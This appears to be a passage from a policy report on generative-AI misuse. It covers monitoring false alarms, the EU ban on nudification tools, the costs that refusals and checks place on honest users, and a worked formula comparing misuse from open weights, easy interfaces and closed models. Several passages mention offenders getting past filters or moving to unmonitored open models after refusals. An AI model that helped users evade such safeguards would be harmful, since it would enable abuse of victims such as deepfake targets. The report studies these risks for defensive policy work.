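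Because misuse is rare, monitoring can flag more innocent users than offenders. Suppose 1,000 of a service's 10 million users are misusing it, and its filter catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. The filter would flag 990 offenders and about 10,000 innocent people. If the company automatically banned every flagged account, about ten of every eleven people banned would have done nothing wrong. It could review flagged accounts by hand or wait for a pattern of requests, but reviewing costs money and waiting gives offenders more time. Klyman found that developers rarely disclose how they enforce their policies, so outsiders can seldom tell how well a company handles false alarms.

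### Limits on open-weight models

Klyman compared the usage policies of 30 developers, 12 of which released the weights of their main models. The open developers prohibited an average of 24.5 uses and the closed ones 20. He suggests one possible reason is that a long list has little downside for a developer that can't enforce it against individuals. It's also unclear whether copyright law protects model weights, so the licences may not be legally enforceable. Companies will probably comply anyway because their lawyers dislike the risk, so a licence restrains a business more than a criminal working at home.

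Some developers make people register or accept terms before they can download a model. This gives the developer a record of who downloaded the first copies, but no control over later ones. Brammer rated the risk of malicious use the same with and without registration. Anyone who can set up a large model can also fill in a form, so registration mostly stops people who couldn't have used the files. For a small model that runs in a desktop app, registration might be the hardest step, but it helps only if the app downloads the model from the developer rather than a repackaged copy from someone else.

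Hosting platforms can refuse to list dangerous models, but they have thousands to check. Klyman cites research showing that Hugging Face and GitHub struggled to enforce their own rules. Enforcement is also hard for cloud companies, because developers' policies differ. Amazon distributed models from seven developers, including itself, and Anthropic's policy matched each of the other six on fewer than 60% of the 127 prohibited uses that Klyman tracked. Amazon would have had to enforce several different sets of rules or apply the strictest version of each rule to every model. Klyman found little evidence that cloud companies had used the available filtering tools to enforce developers' policies.

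Taking down a tool after it has spread is less effective than it sounds, as ARTEX's removal from GitHub showed. Removal may still keep some beginners from finding the tool, so a platform should measure whether new users can find a working copy, not just how many pages it has deleted.

Search engines can undo some of the benefit of a takedown. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament (MEPs). They found 50 MEPs, 46 of them women, who appeared in sexual deepfakes or were associated with them. For 26 MEPs, search results still included pages from domains that the authorities or owners had already taken down. Shultz and colleagues want search engines to remove every result for a domain as soon as authorities seize it.

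The headline finding that one in six women MEPs is affected counts more than manipulated images. Eight women, or about 3% of the women in the parliament, had such an image online. Another category covers 22 MEPs whose names or portraits appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a link to a nudification tool next to a politician's biography or official photo. These pages make misuse easier even if nobody has made an image yet, because visitors no longer have to look for a tool or a picture.

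App stores are in a better position to stop beginners. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, they are often the main way people get nudification apps. On 2 December 2026 the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps from spreading. In an earlier test by the Tech Transparency Project, accounts registered to a 13-year-old could download dozens of them. The test would be easy to repeat, and if the accounts can still download the apps next spring, the stores' measures have failed. Removing the apps from the stores would leave nudification websites running, but teenagers would have to search for them.

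### The EU ban on nudification tools

EU law used to deal with sexual deepfakes mostly after someone had made them. According to Euronews (2026), the EU treated them as a matter of content, privacy and transparency, and no single law prohibited nudification. Shultz and colleagues report that new rules in the US and UK give platforms 48 hours to remove such images. EU law sets no fixed deadline, relies on victims to find and report the images, and puts its strongest duties on the largest platforms, although most of the images are on small sites. A deadline would help, but a fake nude can reach everyone in a school well within 48 hours.

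*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, to ban systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. A company breaks the law if it offers a system intended for this purpose, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The regulation's examples of safeguards include training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and national authorities can withdraw a product from the market.

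The regulation requires safeguards to account for foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification", which comes close to a standard based on the skill needed to defeat them. A company would have trouble defending a filter that an ordinary teenager could get past, but it may not be responsible for an expert who retrains the model. The regulation also places more duties on companies that keep control through a platform or web interface, which may have to track misuse and handle reports of it.

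It is less clear how far the ban reaches open-weight developers. In April, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argued that open-source developers who take appropriate precautions should not be liable when others misuse their systems. The final text is partly in line with this, because the corrections expected of developers depend on how they released the system. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover gateway pages and the misuse of open-weight models. Much of the nudification trade should fall under the ban in any case, since someone who builds a nudification page on another developer's weights is offering a system for the prohibited purpose.

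Many of the sexualised pictures that Grok made last winter would probably not fall under the ban. It does not apply to partly nude images that neither reveal intimate parts nor show sexual activity, so it seems to exclude fake pictures of women in bikinis, though other laws may still cover them.

The ban is also aimed more at companies than at individuals. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* notes that a "deployer" (someone who uses an AI system) breaks the ban only by using the system to make the prohibited material. The Act's original definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. A boy who makes a fake nude of a classmate is therefore more likely to face criminal law than the AI Act.

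A separate duty to mark AI-generated output began to apply to older systems on 2 December. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine for violations at €15 million or 3% of turnover. Machine-readable marks may help platforms find fake images, but they don't stop people from making them.

It is too early to measure the ban's effect, and enforcement may start slowly. In mid-2026 a national regulator told Tech Policy Press that the EU had not fully worked out how national authorities and its own AI Office would divide enforcement (*EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*). The Commission's guidelines are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

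Researchers could later compare visits to nudification sites from EU countries with visits from similar countries outside the EU, before and after 2 December. They would need to look for new sites as well as the 181 that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found, because an operator who had moved to a new address would otherwise appear to have shut down.

### What honest users lose

Added steps also burden people who mean no harm. Luera and colleagues describe neurodivergent people who use chatbots to adjust the tone of their messages at work, and disabled people who need a colleague to check that a system has understood them. An identity check or an unexplained refusal may force such users to ask for help again. Even without extra checks, people with little technical knowledge become frustrated with generative tools and abandon them.

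Small organisations may miss out on the security benefits of vetted programmes. A charity whose only IT person is a volunteer might struggle to show the professional background these programmes require. Yet this is the sort of organisation that leaves forgotten servers unpatched, and attackers' agents are good at finding them.

Solaiman and colleagues point out that refusals and false alarms can put users off a model or the company that offers it, while competition pushes companies towards wider access and less friction. A company that tightens its filters when its rivals don't may lose honest customers to them. Researchers who test safeguards can also lose their accounts. Klyman cites a finding that none of seven major developers fully exempted researchers from its usage policy.

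Identity checks and monitoring reduce users' privacy even when they work. Klyman warns that enforcing a policy often means watching users' conversations closely, which could lead to privacy breaches if the company protects the data poorly. People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and politics, so a leak could do serious harm.

### Do blocked users move to open models?

Restrictions on hosted tools may push people towards open-weight models that nobody monitors. One attacker in the Talos logs switched after repeated refusals, and BabidiGhost carried on after losing his key. But we can infer little from these cases about people who only know how to use a chat page.

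Whether a restriction helps depends on how many offenders move to an open model and how much harm they do there. Suppose the restriction drives away a group of offenders, a share *m* of them moves to an open model, and each person who moves does *r* times as much harm as before. The restriction then prevents a share 1 − *mr* of the group's harm. If half of them move and do as much harm as before, it prevents half. If *mr* is above 1, the restriction increases harm. This could happen if unmonitored offenders carry on for months when a host would have banned them within a week.

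A restriction's effect on total harm probably depends on users' skill. In a hypothetical case, if a fifth of novices move to a weaker model that makes each of them 70% as harmful, the restriction prevents 86% of novices' harm. If 90% of skilled offenders move and each then does 1.2 times as much harm as before, their total harm rises by 8%.

A novice is less likely than a skilled user to move to an alternative because switching takes several steps. The user has to learn that the alternative exists, find it, get it running and learn to use it. A novice with an 80% chance of managing each step would have a 41% chance of managing all four, while a skilled user with a 98% chance at each would have a 92% chance. Simpler desktop apps and ready-made chat pages reduce the number of steps, so a company should recheck its estimate of *m* whenever an easier alternative appears.

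Honest beginners drop out at each step too, and there are far more of them. Suppose a service has a million honest beginners and 100 dishonest ones, and puts four steps of the same difficulty in front of every user. It would turn away about 59 dishonest beginners and 590,000 honest ones. If it put those steps only in front of functions that few beginners need, such as testing other people's networks for weaknesses, most honest beginners would never see them.

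## Estimating how much an interface adds to misuse: a worked example

Before a company puts extra checks in front of honest beginners, it should estimate how much misuse its interface adds. Nobody knows most of the numbers this requires, but a rough calculation can still show which of them matter. The calculation has to start from a baseline, which is the misuse that would happen without the interface.

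### Choosing a baseline

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define the marginal risk of open-weight models as the misuse risk they add beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. They assess it in six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
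3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six could not show by themselves that open models had made anything worse, though the studies weren't necessarily wrong.

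Kapoor and colleagues then assessed two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk low for finding flaws in software, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for sexual images made without consent, partly because of ease of use. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but once someone had fine-tuned a model for the purpose, it was "much easier for nonexperts" to use.

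The judgement about software flaws dates from February 2024, when Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious user who had automated this work with an open model. It is now out of date, because BabidiGhost has since used an open model to find and exploit known flaws on more than a thousand servers. The steps are still sound, but according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools.

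The baseline for a new interface should be the same model with its old interface, plus any other tools people could already use.

### When the baseline keeps rising

Critics worry that if each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next, each can look safe compared with the last while the total risk becomes unacceptable. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts this "post-AI" baseline, which includes the riskiest models already available, with a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023. Suppose a certain crime happens 100 times a year, and ten releases in a row each raise the number by 10%. Every developer could truthfully say that its release added only 10%, but after the tenth there would be about 259 crimes a year.

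Developers don't agree on a baseline either. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that they variously compare a model with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model or competitors' models. The paper lists the resulting build-up of unnoticed risk as an unsolved problem. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge each open-weight release against the one before.

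*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating marginal risk in absolute terms rather than as a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

That advice also answers part of a blunter criticism. A forum post titled *marginal risk is bs* calls the concept an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. It gives the example of a badly secured laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, which other laboratories' carelessness would not excuse. But the laboratory's marginal risk, in absolute terms, is still about 11% a year however many others there are, so an honest calculation would also show that the risk is unacceptable. The criticism works better against companies that report only how they compare with their rivals.

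It works best where several tools could each have enabled the same harm. If two equally easy apps would both have let a man commit a crime, removing either one changes nothing, and each developer can say its marginal risk was zero. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a worker who gets mesothelioma after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough. Some courts would hold every mine liable. An assessor can avoid this problem by reporting two figures, one measured against the tools that existed before language models and one against everything available today.

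### A simple formula

For one kind of misuse over one year, a simple estimate is

harmful uses = the sum, over skill groups, of N × a × c × h

where N is the number of people in the group who intend harm, a is the share of them who can operate the system, c is the chance that the system does what they ask, and h is the chance that the output then leads to harm. A better interface mainly raises a. Safeguards lower c. A person's knowledge of the task and practical means mostly affect h.

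The numbers in this example are invented only to show how the factors interact. They are not estimates of any real crime.

| | Low skill | High skill |
|---|---|---|
| People who intend harm (N) | 10,000 | 200 |
| Share who can operate bare weights (a) | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Share who can operate an easy interface (a) | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Chance that an open model does what they ask (c) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance that a closed model does what they ask (c) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
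| Chance that the output leads to harm (h) | 0.02 | 0.2 |

With bare open weights, the low-skilled group produces 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.02 = 1.8 harmful uses, and the high-skilled group produces 200 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 32.4. The same calculation for the other systems gives these totals:

| System | Low skill | High skill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open model, weights only | 1.8 | 32.4 | 34.2 |
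| Open model, easy interface | 108 | 34.2 | 142.2 |
| Closed model, easy interface | 36 | 11.4 | 47.4 |

Giving the open model an easy interface adds 108 harmful uses. About 106 of them come from low-skilled people, because skilled people hardly need the interface.

The easy-to-use closed model produces more harm than the bare open weights because it has many more users, even though it refuses most harmful requests. When both models are equally easy to use, the open one produces three times as much harm because it complies with harmful requests three times as often. An estimate of misuse should therefore account for both the interface and the weights.

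With the easy interface, the closed model's total harm is 158 × c, so c would have to drop below about 0.22 for the total to be lower than with the bare weights. The service would have to block or fail at nearly four in five harmful requests, compared with seven in ten in the example.

### What a capable agent changes

Now suppose the easy interface is a coding agent that takes over some of the later steps, raising h for low-skilled people from 0.02 to 0.1. Nothing else changes.

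The easy open model now produces 574.2 harmful uses and the easy closed model 191.4. Low-skilled people account for 94% of the harmful uses in both. The total for the bare weights stays at 34.2, because their users have no agent. Even if low-skilled people with bare weights had the higher h, that total would be only 41.4.

The closed model also needs much stronger safeguards. For its misuse to fall below that of the bare weights, c would have to drop to about 0.05, which means the service would need to stop roughly 95% of harmful requests. A filter that was almost adequate for a chat page could therefore fall far short for an agent running the same model.

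The example is unfair to agents in one respect, because it assumes they don't help skilled people at all. The penetration-testing trial suggests otherwise.

### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

These totals include harm that some people would have caused with older tools, which must be subtracted to get marginal risk. Suppose that 2% of low-skilled people and 90% of skilled people can operate those tools, that the tools do what the user wants 60% of the time, and that h is the same as in the chat example. With older tools, low-skilled people would then account for 2.4 harmful uses and skilled people for 21.6, or 24 in total.

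Subtracting 24 from each total gives the wrong result for the closed model. Skilled people cause 11.4 harmful uses with it and 21.6 without it, so the subtraction would imply that the closed model prevents about ten harmful uses. But a skilled attacker whom the model refuses can go back to his old tools. The subtraction should be done separately for each group, with any negative result counted as zero.

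| System | Total harmful uses | Added to older tools |
|---|---|---|
| Open model, weights only | 34.2 | 10.8 |
| Open model, easy interface | 142.2 | 118.2 |
| Closed model, easy interface | 47.4 | 33.6 |

The easy-to-use closed model caused only about 1.4 times as much total harm as the bare weights, but about three times as much harm beyond what older tools already allowed. This is because most of the harm from the bare weights came from people who could have done it without them. Assessors who don't subtract the harm already possible with older tools will therefore tend to understate how much of the added risk comes from ease of use.

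### A competitor's model as the baseline

The same approach can test an argument that AI companies make. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six companies' safety frameworks referred, directly or indirectly, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection, as long as this did not meaningfully increase overall risk.

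Williams and colleagues point out that this reasoning works only if bad actors know about the riskier model and can easily switch to it. They think switching is usually easy, but that moving from a closed model to an open one may be harder.

Suppose the bare open weights and the easy closed model are both available. Skilled people get more from the weights, and low-skilled people get more from the closed service. If each group uses the system that suits it better, there are 32.4 + 36 = 68.4 harmful uses. Now suppose the closed developer removes its safeguards because it decides they achieve little when an equally capable open model exists. With c at 0.9, its service produces 142.2 harmful uses, more than twice the earlier total of 68.4.

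The developer was right that its safeguards did nothing to stop skilled people, but it wrongly treated a model that 1% of low-skilled people can operate as equivalent to one that 60% can operate. Before a company relaxes its safeguards to match a rival's, it should check that the rival's model is as easy to use as its own, not only as capable.

### How far the result depends on the numbers

The claim that an easy-to-use closed model is worse than bare open weights is sensitive to its assumptions. The table below changes one assumption at a time from the original chat example. The results are shown before subtracting the baseline.

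| Change | Open, weights only | Open, easy | Closed, easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 142.2 | 47.4 |
| Newcomers are half as likely to cause harm | 34.2 | 89.1 | 29.7 |
| 1,000 low-skilled people, not 10,000 | 32.6 | 45.0 | 15.0 |
| Each harmful use by a skilled person counts ten times | 325.8 | 450 | 150 |
| Up to ten harmful uses each, with bans on the closed service | 342 | 1,422 | 95 |

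In every row but the top one, the easy closed model does less harm than the bare weights. The easy open model does the most harm in every row.

#### Newcomers and skill

The formula treats a, c and h as independent within each group, which they aren't. The 100 low-skilled people who can get bare weights running are probably more capable than the 5,900 whom an easy interface adds, so h should be lower for the 5,900. Halving it for them is enough to bring the estimate for the closed model below the estimate for the bare weights.

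Skill also affects c, since experienced people are better at getting past safeguards. If c on the closed service were 0.2 for low-skilled people and 0.7 for skilled people, the total would be 50.6, close to the original 47.4. But skilled people would cause more than half of the harm instead of about a quarter, so the company would need different safeguards.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, suggest handling such links by including a shared cause, such as the attacker's skill, in the model. Splitting people into skill groups is a crude version of this. Five groups would be better than two if there were enough data to make estimates for each.

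#### The number of people who intend harm

N is the hardest number to find. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine security experts to estimate how AI would change each part of one kind of attack. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities.

The ranking of the systems depends on the ratio of low-skilled to skilled people, not on the size of either group. The easy closed model is worse than the bare weights only if that ratio is more than about 31 to one. In the example, it is 50 to one. An assessor who can't count either group may still be able to judge whether the ratio for a particular crime is above that threshold. It surely is for harassment with fake images, and probably isn't for breaking into well-defended banks.

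An easy interface can also increase N. Many of the people who asked Grok to undress women presumably had not planned to until they saw others doing it.

#### Repeat use and bans

The formula counts each person once, but many offenders continue until someone stops them. In the last row of the table, everyone who causes harm would do so ten times if nobody stopped them. The closed service catches and permanently bans half of the remaining offenders after each harmful use, so they average about two harmful uses each. Catching only 8% each time would still bring the closed service's total below that of the bare weights.

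This is a strong argument for hosted models, but it depends on the bans working. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) more realistically treats a ban as extra hours the user must spend to regain access. A ban also can't prevent a single catastrophic act if it comes afterwards.

#### Severity

The formula counts every harmful use equally, even though a skilled attacker who shuts down a hospital does more damage than a beginner who steals a few passwords. If a harmful use by a skilled person is more than about 1.6 times as bad as one by a beginner, the easy closed model is no longer worse than the bare weights. With the coding agent, the threshold rises to about 8.5 times. The more agents help beginners, the more severe experts' misuse must be, relative to beginners', to justify concentrating on experts.

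Murray and colleagues' models include the damage from each successful attack and the number of attempts per attacker. Across nine kinds of cyberattack, they found no consistent pattern in whether AI helped low-skilled or high-skilled attackers more. They advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, and the invented figures in this example are even less suitable.

### Measuring ease of use in hours

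A yes-or-no factor such as *a* doesn't capture differences in how much effort people will make. Clymer and colleagues' model instead uses the time people are willing to spend, which affects their average chance of success. The model multiplies that chance by the number of attempts a year and the damage from a success. The difference between the results with and without the AI assistant is the assistant's contribution.

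The calculation treats safeguards as hours lost. If it also treated an interface as hours saved, an assessor could compare the two directly. Suppose a novice is willing to spend 40 hours on a crime and would need 30 of them to install and configure the software. A one-click installer would save him nearly all of those 30 hours. If the same product had a filter that took five hours to bypass, he would still have about 25 more hours for the crime itself than he would without the product.

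Clymer and colleagues call their model a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters. It also assumes a fixed number of attempts each year, which would be wrong for any interface that attracts new people. Anyone adapting it would have to let the number of attempts grow as the hours required fell.

### Which evidence informs which factor

| Factor | Useful evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
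| Number of people (N) | Abuse reports, victim surveys, underground forums | People on unmonitored models are missing |
| Share able to operate it (a) | Tests in which people with low computer literacy install and start the software | Volunteers may be less determined than criminals |
| Chance it does what they ask (c) | Benchmarks, and red-teaming, in which experts try to get harmful help | Experts may succeed where novices would not |
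| Chance of harm (h) | Uplift trials and incident logs | Trials stop short of real harm, and logs omit people who gave up |
| Baseline | Trial groups without a model, and crime records from before its release | Other tools and defences change too |

Murray and colleagues consider uplift trials and red-teaming the most comprehensive evidence about a model's effect, but they use benchmarks because trials are expensive and go out of date quickly. Benchmarks run without a human user, so they provide almost no information about a. An assessor who relies on them alone could compare two models well and still miss the effect of giving either one a better interface.

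An accurate figure can mislead if it is used for the wrong parameter. Participants in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues did not have to set up the software, so the trial can inform h but not a. BabidiGhost's success rate of about one in 18 was per target, while h is a rate per person, so using that rate for h would badly understate the danger.

The four-group trial outlined earlier would measure a and c together, along with the part of h that a practice network can reproduce. That would be enough to compare two interfaces, but to choose a safeguard, the company would also need to know where people failed, because a better filter would not affect people who could not install the program.
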